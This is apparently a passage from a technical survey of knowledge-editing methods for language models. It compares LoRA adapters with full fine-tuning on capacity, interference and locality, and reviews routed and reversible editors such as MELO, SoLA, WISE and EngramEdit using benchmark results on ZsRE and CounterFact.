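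LoRA needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning because changes to $A$ hardly affect the output while $B$ is still close to zero. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared the two methods on 14 Llama and Qwen models. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and early evidence suggested about 15 times for runs of under a hundred steps, which is as long as most edits take. Using the same learning rate for both methods will probably make LoRA look less disruptive and less effective than it would be at its own best rate.

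LoRA also saves some computation because it never computes the gradient of $W_0$. For a square matrix of width $N$, Thinking Machines counts $3N^2$ multiplications per token for full fine-tuning and $2N^2 + 6Nr$ for LoRA. With a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8, LoRA needs 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

### Low rank limits direction, not size

At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a$. Leaving out the scaling constant, the output for an input $v$ changes by

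$$BAv = (a \cdot v)\,b$$

The outputs for all questions therefore move along the same line, the direction of $b$. A rank of $r$ allows $r$ independent directions. But nothing limits the length of $b$, so training can make the change along $b$ arbitrarily large.

A single edit changes the weights in very few directions. In the interference formula, a training step on one token changes the full matrix by $-\eta\,d\,u^{\top}$, which has rank 1. For a text of 16 tokens, the gradient has rank at most 16, so a rank-16 adapter could represent the entire first step of full fine-tuning. Low rank restricts training only when the data push the weights in many more than 16 directions.

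The adapter also has ample capacity to learn the new fact and overfit it. Thinking Machines cites earlier work that found neural networks can store about 2 bits per weight. Even at rank 1, LoRA on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights, enough for about 6 million bits. If the model gave "Steve" a probability of 1% before the edit, learning that token takes under 7 bits.

Compressing the input can even make unrelated questions look more alike. In the first step of gradient descent, only $B$ changes, and the side effect on another question depends on $(Au)\cdot(Av)$ instead of $u \cdot v$. The table uses the earlier layer with three inputs and shows how much the "Steve Jobs" score rises on other questions for each point it rises on the edited question. The two rank-1 columns use different starting values for $A$.

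| Question | Full matrix | $A = (1, 1, 1)$ | $A = (1, -1, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who founded Microsoft? (the edit) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Who founded Amazon? | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| What is the capital of France? | 0.10 | 1.25 | 1.49 |

The second adapter happens to protect the Amazon answer, but both change the France answer more than the edited answer. More generally, if two inputs are at right angles, a random $A$ of rank $r$ typically gives their compressed versions a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{r}$ in size. This is 0.25 at rank 16 and 1, meaning complete overlap, at rank 1. The calculation describes only the start of training, because training also changes $A$ and can make it pick out the edited input.

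### Learning less and forgetting less

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using either about 100,000 prompts with responses or about 20 billion tokens of text. LoRA learned less of the new material than full fine-tuning but forgot less of what the model already knew. This is good evidence about teaching a model a subject, where full fine-tuning can use many directions that a low rank excludes. An edit to one fact hardly needs those directions, so the result may not apply to it.

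Yang and colleagues tested two variants of LoRA on edits. AdaLoRA estimates how important each weight matrix is and gives the more important ones a larger share of the trainable weights. RoseLoRA makes the product $BA$ sparse, so only a small fraction of the original weights changes.

In the depth-first tests on ZsRE, Llama-3-8B kept more capability with AdaLoRA than with FT-M, but AdaLoRA learned only 3.8% of the edits. Breadth-first training raised its reliability to 90.5%, so the adapter had enough capacity for the edits and the earlier failure came from the order of training. RoseLoRA preserved capability almost perfectly because it changed the model very little, and it learned at most 1% of the edits in either order.

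The breadth-first results are a fairer comparison, since the models learned nearly all the edits with both FT-M and AdaLoRA. Yang and colleagues obtained these figures with 1,000 CounterFact edits, training on one example at a time:

| Model | FT-M: reliability / generalization / capability | AdaLoRA: reliability / generalization / capability | Capability before editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99.9% / 75.1% / 30.9% | 96.3% / 44.1% / 39.3% | 57.3% |
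| Mistral-7B | 99.9% / 59.1% / 20.5% | 95.5% / 44.7% / 39.6% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% / 35.4% / 33.2% | 97.0% / 19.1% / 53.2% | 58.5% |

AdaLoRA preserved more capability than FT-M in every model, by 8 to 20 points, but its generalization was 14 to 31 points lower. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because FT-M trains one layer's MLP while AdaLoRA changes several matrices.

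Larger batches can also give this protection without low rank, since they raised FT-M's capability above AdaLoRA's. Yang and colleagues found that larger batches also lowered generalization more for AdaLoRA than for FT-M. This is consistent with Thinking Machines' finding that large batches sometimes raise LoRA's loss more than full fine-tuning's, and that a higher rank doesn't help.

### Does low rank protect neighbouring facts?

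Capability tests can't answer this question, and the comparison above has no locality scores. The closest to a controlled test is Gangadhar and Stratos's comparison on GPT-2 XL. They used LoRA only to save computation and wanted to check that it wasn't responsible for their good results. Using LoRA lowered generalization from 91.2% to 86.5% and left locality almost unchanged.

When the training data contained only the edits, LoRA did not prevent severe damage. Gangadhar and Stratos also compared LoRA with ordinary training of a single layer, layer 21 of GPT-J:

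| Training on edits alone | CounterFact: reliability / generalization / locality | ZsRE: reliability / generalization / locality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% / 17.7% / 83.5% | 26.4% / 25.8% / 27.0% |
| LoRA | 79.6% / 58.5% / 36.8% | 99.9% / 98.9% / 21.4% |
| One layer, without LoRA | 99.9% / 63.3% / 42.0% | 99.9% / 87.4% / 20.5% |

Training one layer was better on all three measures on CounterFact. On ZsRE, LoRA generalized better and locality was about the same.

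For single edits, the evidence is worse for LoRA. In the OVERTONE experiments on Llama-3-8B, locality on ZsRE was 38.9% with LoRA and 79.4% with FT-M when both used the ordinary loss. Again, the methods differ in more than rank, but the result shows that a low-rank update can badly overfit one fact.

### Keeping successive adapters apart

O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, using either rank-16 LoRA or full fine-tuning. They set the learning rate to 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00003 for full fine-tuning, choosing the latter so that the model learned the first fact about as well as with LoRA.

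With both kinds of update, the gap between the lenient and strict scores was large after training on repeated statements and small after training on varied examples. O'Neill and colleagues then compared 15 combinations of data, training method and type of update. Models with a larger gap after the first fact tended to retain less after twenty facts, with a rank correlation of −0.68.

They also tested whether successive adapters forget less if they read different parts of the input. For this they adapted O-LoRA, a method from 2023 that keeps every earlier adapter frozen and active and adds a penalty to the loss when training adapter $k$:

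$$\lambda \sum_{i<k} \lVert A_i A_k^{\top} \rVert_F^2$$

The penalty is zero when every row of the new $A$ is at right angles to every row of the earlier ones. It reduced the average overlap between adapters as intended, from 0.0076 to 0.0029 on a scale where 1 means identical. But after twenty facts, the model correctly answered 46.7% of application and composition questions about the first nineteen with the penalty, 44.4% without it, and 45.6% with ordinary merged adapters. With only three runs of each, these differences are too small to show a benefit.

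One likely reason is that there was little overlap to remove, because the adapters were already almost as separate as random ones. Qwen3-4B's hidden state has 2,560 entries, and two random sets of 16 directions in a space of that size overlap by 16/2,560 on average, or about 0.006.

The penalty also compares adapters with each other, not with the questions the model has to answer. Suppose one adapter uses the first entry of the input and another uses the second, so $A_1 = (1, 0)$ and $A_2 = (0, 1)$. They are at right angles, but an input of $(1, 1)$ activates both, so a later adapter can still change the answer to a question about an earlier fact.

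### Ten facts in a rank-1 adapter

An adapter with plenty of room for new facts can still damage old ones. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) wrote 21,036 questions from DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia, and asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each one with ten different prompts. The model always answered 2,732 of them correctly and never answered 14,373 correctly. They then trained rank-1 adapters on the model's MLPs, using between 1 and 3,000 of the facts it didn't know.

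Storage was not a problem. Trained on the new facts alone, the model learned at least 98% of them at every size, including 3,000. The table shows how many of the 2,732 well-known facts it could no longer answer with any of the ten prompts:

| New facts | Known facts added to the training data for each new one | Well-known facts lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 (0.2%) |
| 10 | 0 | 409 (15.0%) |
| 50 | 0 | 392 (14.3%) |
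| 100 | 0 | 314 (11.5%) |
| 500 | 1 | 802 (29.4%) |
| 500 | 10 | 1,134 (41.5%) |

Training a LoRA adapter on ten facts made the model lose 15% of the facts it had previously answered most reliably, although an adapter of the same size could store 3,000 facts.

Pletenev and colleagues recommend mixing known facts into the training data, but their results are mixed. When they trained on ten new facts and added ten known ones for each, a broad measure of forgetting, which also counts facts the model now answers correctly less often, fell from 0.245 to 0.158, but the number of well-known facts lost completely rose from 409 to 512. With 3,000 new facts and ten known ones for each, the model learned only 48% of the new facts in ten passes over the data.

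After the model was trained on ten facts, its answers also became more uniform. It gave "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times in about 210,000 answers, and the number of different answers fell from about 48,000 to between 22,000 and 23,000. It had declined to answer about 15% of the questions before training and none afterward.

This resembles overfitting to the edit, but Alençon was probably not one of the ten training answers. In the run without added known facts, such overused answers accounted for 29% of the well-known facts lost, and answers from the training data for only 4%. With 500 new facts, the share due to training answers rose to 22–23%, which is clearer evidence of overfitting to the edits. All these results are for rank 1, with no full fine-tuning for comparison, so we can't tell whether the low rank reduced or increased the damage.

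### When an adapter fills up

In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much information an adapter can hold. They trained adapters with ranks from 2 to 1,024 on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using 1,000 to 20,000 tokens of new facts. The facts were either CounterFact edits or the phone numbers of invented people, for which only an exact answer counted as correct.

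Adapters with higher ranks held more data. At any given rank, accuracy stayed high up to a certain amount of data and then fell sharply. An adapter's efficiency is the largest amount of data it could hold at a chosen accuracy, divided by its number of trainable weights. Efficiency was highest at low ranks, such as 4. If raising the rank from 4 to 16 doubled the amount held, for example, efficiency would halve because the adapter would have four times as many weights.

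These limits are far below the theoretical 2 bits per weight. At that rate, a rank-2 adapter on all of Llama-3.1-8B could hold about 12 million bits, while 20,000 tokens contain only 200,000 bits even at a generous 10 bits each. The theoretical figure assumes very long training, whereas Back and colleagues trained for 1,500 steps. An adapter can therefore fail to learn a set of facts that is far smaller than its theoretical capacity.

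The form of the training text also affected how much the model learned. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 3.2 out of 10 on questions about 15 recent research papers after training on the original text, and 5.9 after training on 40 question-answer pairs per paper. Training on a mixture of the original text, summaries, rewrites and question-answer pairs raised the average to 6.8. Two variants of LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA, brought no consistent improvement.

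Thinking Machines had reached a similar conclusion about capacity in 2025, using much larger datasets for instruction-following and reasoning. With ranks from 1 to 512, LoRA's loss followed that of full fine-tuning until the adapter neared its capacity, after which LoRA learned more slowly. The earlier finding that LoRA learns less therefore applies mainly when the data exceed what the adapter can hold.

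Whether LoRA matched full fine-tuning also depended on where the adapters were placed. Adapters on attention alone did worse than adapters on the MLPs, even with about the same number of weights (0.25 billion and 0.24 billion). Back and colleagues also found MLPs better for storing facts, and adapters in the first 16 layers of Llama-3.1-8B generally stored more than adapters in the last 16.

The two studies can help in choosing a LoRA rank large enough to learn the edits. They don't show which rank limits damage to neighbouring facts, because neither study tested those facts.

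### Changing hidden states instead of weights

Representation fine-tuning leaves all the weights frozen and trains a small function that alters the hidden state at chosen layers and tokens. In ReFT, a method from 2024, the function is

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Ah + b - Rh)$$

The $r$ rows of $R$ are directions at right angles to each other. $Rh$ gives the hidden state's current position along them, and $Ah + b$ gives the position it should have. ReFT moves the state by the difference.

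Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Efficient, Scalable, and Continual Knowledge Editing with Basis-Level Representation Fine-Tuning*, prove that a linear function like this has to trade generalization against locality. They assume that a hidden state keeps its meaning if it moves less than a certain distance. Here is an example with invented distances:

1. The edit has to move the hidden state for "Who founded Microsoft?" to a target 10 units away. To generalize, it must also move every state within 1 unit of the starting point to within 1 unit of the target.
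2. Because the function is linear, a state 3 units from the starting point must then land within 3 units of the target.
3. Suppose a state for an unrelated fact lies 3 units from the starting point and keeps its meaning if it moves less than 2 units. The edit moves it at least $10 - 3 - 3 = 4$ units, so the model loses that fact.

A higher rank doesn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on the number of directions. LoRA faces a similar difficulty within a single layer, since its change, $BAx$, is also linear in the input.

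Their method, BaFT, gives each direction $r_k$ its own weight, which depends on the hidden state:

$$\Phi(h) = h + \sum_{k=1}^{r} w_k(h)\,r_k\,(a_k^{\top}h + b_k - r_k^{\top}h)$$

Each $w_k(h)$ lies between 0 and 1. If the weights are close to 1 for questions about Microsoft's founder and close to 0 for questions about Amazon, the edit affects only the questions about Microsoft's founder. If all the weights are fixed at 1, BaFT is the same as ReFT. Training encourages the model to use all the directions across many edits, because using the same few every time would make BaFT equivalent to a smaller ReFT.

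Liu and colleagues tested BaFT on five datasets and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. They report that it did about as well as the strongest competitor, which stores new facts in an external memory and has 10 to 20 times as many trainable parameters. BaFT's effect depends on the hidden state, so it can't be merged into the original weights and has to run as an extra function whenever the model answers.

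Some of BaFT's advantage over ReFT may also come from its training data. When examples of unrelated facts are available, BaFT adds a loss term that pushes the weights down for those facts and up for the edits. ReFT trains only on the new answers.

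## Can edits be kept apart from the model's own weights?

A merged LoRA module affects every question, including those unrelated to the edit. The alternative is to freeze the original weights, store each edit or group of edits in its own small module, and switch that module on only for questions within its scope. An edit's scope is the set of questions whose right answer it changes. "Who established Microsoft?" is within the scope of the Steve Jobs edit, while "Who is the founder of Amazon?" is outside it. When all the modules are off, the model gives exactly the same answer as before any editing.

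It is difficult to tell which questions an edit should apply to. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, trained a separate network, called a scope classifier, to do this. Their system, SERAC, saves each edit as text, and the classifier estimates the probability that a new question falls within each edit's scope. If the highest probability is at least 50%, a second small model answers using that edit. Otherwise, the original model answers.

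The hardest questions are those near the boundary of an edit's scope. After an edit that makes Boris Johnson the UK prime minister, "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM" is in scope, though it doesn't mention Johnson. After an edit about the class of the ship USS Lawrence, a question about the class of USS Sumner is out of scope, though only the ship's name differs.

### How MELO chooses an adapter

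Later methods used the original model for every question and switched adapters on and off inside it. *MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) splits a LoRA module into blocks and trains one block on each batch of edits, so a later batch can't overwrite an earlier one. With two ranks per block, the first batch trains columns 1 and 2 of $B$ and rows 1 and 2 of $A$, the second trains columns and rows 3 and 4, and so on.

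MELO also keeps an index. For each edit it stores a key, which is a hidden state from a layer below the adapters, and the number of the block that holds the edit. Nearby keys form a cluster with a centre and a radius. Suppose new clusters start with a radius of 10, and the cluster nearest to a new edit also has a radius of 10:

- If the new key is 25 units from the centre, it starts its own cluster.
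- If it is 15 units away and has the same answer as the cluster, the cluster's radius grows to 15.
- If it is 15 units away and has a different answer, the old cluster shrinks and the new key starts a cluster with a radius of 7.5. MELO deletes any earlier edits that now fall outside the old cluster.

When a question arrives, MELO goes through four steps:

1. It runs the question through the model as far as the index layer and reads off the hidden state.
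2. It finds the nearest cluster centre and measures the distance to it.
3. If the distance is within the cluster's radius, it finds the closest key in the cluster and adds the matching block to the frozen weights.
4. If the distance is larger, it adds zero, so the original weights answer alone.

Yu, Chen and colleagues tested this on T5-Small, an old model with 60 million weights. After a sequence of ZsRE edits, MELO scored 0.98 on the edits, 0.97 on rephrasings and 0.72 on unrelated questions. Ordinary LoRA scored 0.26, 0.15 and 0.33. Making the blocks larger didn't change the score on unrelated questions, because the blocks were off for those questions. Taking the keys from the first layer lowered that score sharply, probably because early hidden states reflect wording more than meaning.

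### One adapter per edit, with an undo

MELO's cluster centres move as new edits arrive. In *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026) found that the more often the centres moved, the more often MELO retrieved a different block from the one it had trained for that input. Their method, SoLA, gives every edit a separate LoRA module and freezes the module and its key after training. For a new question, it finds the nearest key and switches on that key's module if the distance is below 0.01.

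Deleting an edit's key undoes the edit, because no question can then reach its module. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this by making five ZsRE edits and deleting the keys of four. The model returned to its old answers for those four, and the fifth edit kept working. One of the deleted edits had changed the model's answer for the constellation of the star Nu Cancri from Hydra to Cancer, and the model then answered "Hydra" again. They describe SoLA as the first reversible editor, although deleting an entry from SERAC's saved text should have the same effect. Edits in shared weights are harder to undo, since restoring an old copy of the weights also removes every later edit.

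SoLA's scores on ZsRE were only 0.01 above MELO's, and Luo and colleagues report no separate score for rephrasings. They include a plot in which the rephrasings of five questions lie close to the originals. The plot uses t-SNE, which distorts distances, so it can't show whether those rephrasings would pass a threshold of 0.01.

### Storing 10,000 edits

With a separate module for each edit, storage grows in proportion to the number of edits. These are the figures for Llama-3-8B at two bytes per weight:

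| Stored for each edit | One edit | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy of the model | 16 GB | 160 TB |
| One down-projection | 117 MB | 1.17 TB |
| Rank-8 adapter on that matrix | 0.29 MB | 2.9 GB |
| Rank-1 adapter on that matrix | 0.04 MB | 0.37 GB |

A key of 4,096 numbers adds 8 KB per edit, or 82 MB for 10,000 edits. Rank-8 adapters would take up as much space as the model after about 54,000 edits. Several edits can share a module. MELO put 100 edits in each block and needed only about 123,000 extra weights for 1,000 edits to T5-Small. However, edits within a block can interfere with one another.

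Adapters on many matrices take far more storage. In *LadderEdit*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) needed 100.93 GB to store 10,000 separate LoRA edits to Llama-3-8B. That is about 10 MB each, close to the 9.4 MB that rank-8 adapters on all 32 down-projections would take. For each finished adapter, their method predicts the lowest rank likely to be enough, reduces the adapter to that rank and checks whether the edit still passes tests of reliability, generalization and locality. If it fails, the method raises the rank one step at a time until it passes. This cut the total to 19.44 GB.

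About 81% of ZsRE edits and 76% of CounterFact edits passed at rank 1. For another 4% to 7%, the rank-1 version passed and the full adapter failed, which suggests the full adapter had overfitted. Compressing every edit also worked much better than discarding some. In a test with 512 edits, keeping all of them at rank 1 gave a combined score of 0.75 to 0.77 and took less memory than keeping about 91 in full, which scored 0.42 to 0.43.

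### When the router makes a mistake

Yu, Qiu and colleagues gave their system the right edit for each test question, so their scores for LadderEdit include no routing errors. In use, a router has to find the edit itself. Suppose it sends a share $q$ of rephrasings to the right module, which answers a share $g$ of them correctly. Suppose it also switches a module on for a share $f$ of neighbouring questions, and the module changes a share $h$ of those answers. Then, roughly,

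$$\text{generalization} = q\,g, \qquad \text{locality} = 1 - f\,h$$

With $q = 0.6$ and $g = 0.95$, the system answers only 57% of rephrasings correctly, even though the module has learned the fact well. A wider radius raises $q$ but tends to raise $f$ too. Sometimes no radius can include a rephrasing without also including a question about a different fact. If "Who founded Amazon?" is 3 units from the key and "Which entrepreneur started Microsoft?" is 4 units away, any radius that includes the second question also includes the first.

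Zhang and Huang (2026), in *When to Write and When to Suppress*, measured how often routers switch on for questions an edit shouldn't affect. CounterFact's neighbouring questions ask about the same relation as the edit but for a different subject, so they look much like it. A router that compared questions by the similarity of their embeddings, vectors meant to represent meaning, correctly left alone only 49% of these questions, while a router that checked for the subject's name left alone 98%. But on a ZsRE test in which the unrelated questions were about the same subject as the edit, the name-matching router switched on for every one, while the embedding router left 90% alone.

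A router can therefore overfit to the subject or the relation, just as weights can. The best router on CounterFact, a small trained network, recognized every training prompt and correctly ignored 98.5% of neighbouring questions. Its overall accuracy was only 86.7%, so most of its errors must have been missed rephrasings.

Zhang and Huang reduced the damage with two adapters. When their router finds a relevant edit, the system puts the retrieved fact in the prompt and uses one adapter to favour the new answer. Otherwise, it uses a second adapter trained to favour the original answer. On ZsRE with Llama-3.1-8B, locality was 76% with a single adapter and 88% with both. The unedited model scored 82%, so the second adapter did more than protect existing answers.

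### All edits in one side matrix

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, avoided growing storage by writing all the edits into one copy of a down-projection. For Llama-3-8B, the final copy takes 117 MB however many edits it holds. WISE chooses between the original matrix $W$ and the edited copy $W'$ by measuring how much their outputs differ for a question $x$:

$$\Delta(x) = \lVert a(x)\,(W' - W)\rVert_2$$

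Here $a(x)$ is the matrix's input. WISE uses the copy if $\Delta(x)$ exceeds a threshold, the smallest value any edit has produced so far. If the first three edits produce 12, 9 and 15, the threshold is 9. If a fourth produces 7, the threshold falls to 7, and questions with values between 7 and 9 also go to the copy. An extra loss term raises $\Delta(x)$ for edits and lowers it for unrelated questions. To reduce overwriting, WISE divides the edits into groups, trains each group on a random subset of the copy's weights, and merges the results.

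After 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-2-7B, WISE scored 77% on reliability, 72% on generalization and 100% on locality. GRACE, which replaces hidden states when a question is close to a stored key, scored 93%, 8% and 100%. Its generalization score is low because its router is narrow and matches the training prompts but almost none of their rephrasings.

WISE did much worse in the 3,000-edit comparison by Yang and colleagues, in which the models wrote their answers freely. The table gives its reliability:

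| Dataset | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 4.2% | 15.9% | 7.7% |
| CounterFact | 19.8% | 25.1% | 20.2% |
| WikiBigEdit | 30.3% | 38.0% | 34.4% |

LocFT-BF, which writes to the model's own weights, scored about 99% or more in all nine cases. WISE's threshold should let nearly all training prompts through, so a likely cause is that thousands of edits overwrote one another in the shared matrix. The comparison didn't test the router separately, so routing errors are still possible.

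The main argument for separate modules is locality. Yu, Qiu and colleagues retested several editors with their own routers, and these are the results for Llama-3-8B after 2,000 edits:

| Editor | ZsRE: reliability / generalization / locality | CounterFact: reliability / locality |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 100% / 34% / 100% | 62% / 95% |
| WISE | 55% / 52% / 100% | 45% / 77% |
| MELO | 55% / 49% / 89% | 34% / 71% |
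| AlphaEdit | 62% / 58% / 21% | 42% / 22% |

WISE, MELO and GRACE, which keep edits in separate modules, all protected the model's other answers far better than AlphaEdit, which changes the model's own weights. But the protection is complete only while the module stays off. WISE and MELO lost more locality on CounterFact, whose neighbouring questions are closer to the edits and so more likely to switch a module on by mistake. GRACE kept its locality, but the edited model gave the new answer to only a third of the ZsRE rephrasings.

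### Writing to a memory built into the model

Some recent models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, already contain a lookup memory that stores vectors for short sequences of tokens, called n-grams. The model uses a vector whenever its n-gram appears in the text. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) writes edits into this memory and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The router is an exact text match, which needs no training.

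EngramEdit works in four steps:

1. The model writes four rephrasings of the edit prompt.
2. Gradient descent finds one change to the memory's output that makes the model give the new answer to all five versions.
3. The method lists the n-grams of two, three and four tokens that end at the subject's last token in each version.
4. It calculates changes to the n-gram vectors that together come close to the required change in output.

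The last step minimizes

$$\lVert MU - T\rVert_F^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \lVert u_j\rVert_2^2$$

where $M$ records which versions contain which n-grams, $T$ holds the required changes, and each row $u_j$ of $U$ is the change to one n-gram's vector. The penalty $\lambda_j$ is larger for short and common n-grams because they appear in more unrelated text. Suppose the output has to change by 11 units, and the penalties are 0.5 for "of Microsoft" and 0.125 for "founder of Microsoft". The solution changes the first by 2 and the second by 8. This gives 10 of the 11 units, mostly through the more specific phrase.

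Cai and colleagues also fine-tuned the memory directly, using either the n-grams at every token of the prompt or only those at the subject's last token. They tested LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 68.5 billion weights, 31.4 billion of them in the memory. The table shows the results after 2,000 CounterFact edits:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
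| Fine-tuning one layer's MLPs | 94.9% | 63.6% | 43.8% |
| Fine-tuning the memory, all tokens | 93.9% | 40.7% | 66.6% |
| Fine-tuning the memory, subject only | 99.0% | 59.1% | 85.2% |
| The same, with four rephrasings | 99.0% | 90.7% | 85.0% |
| EngramEdit, with four rephrasings | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |

Fine-tuning only the memory at the subject protected other facts as well as EngramEdit did, and adding rephrasings closed most of the gap in generalization. So on this dataset, much of EngramEdit's success comes from where it writes the edit and from its varied training text. Its calculation mattered more on ZsRE, where EngramEdit reached 97.3% reliability and 93.7% generalization, compared with 67.2% and 64.2% for fine-tuning the memory with the same rephrasings.

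EngramEdit's reliability and generalization stayed high over 5,000 edits on both datasets. After 5,000 CounterFact edits, the model kept more than 96% of its original average score on six capability tests, each with 100 questions. But after the first 2,000 ZsRE edits, it kept only about 87% of the right answers it had originally given to unrelated questions, a fairly large loss for a method meant to leave other facts unchanged.

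Text matching makes both kinds of routing error. About 2% of CounterFact's rephrasings contained none of the n-grams that EngramEdit had changed for that fact, and these accounted for half of the failures to generalize. More than 92% of the new errors on unrelated questions involved a changed n-gram. The tests don't include other questions about the edited subject. "The headquarters of Microsoft" contains "of Microsoft", so an edit to the founder could affect the answer. The penalty on short n-grams makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

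Text matching may help when a model reasons in steps, because writing out an intermediate fact can bring a changed n-gram into the text. On two-step questions, EngramEdit's accuracy rose from 9.5% with direct answers to 36.9% with written reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 12.6% with written reasoning.

EngramEdit stores its changes separately and adds them to the memory's output. Each edit covers up to 15 n-grams. If the change for each n-gram has 3,072 numbers, the length of the model's token embeddings, an edit takes at most about 92 KB at two bytes per number. That is less than a third the size of a rank-8 adapter on one down-projection of Llama-3-8B. But Llama-3-8B has no such memory, so the method can't edit it.
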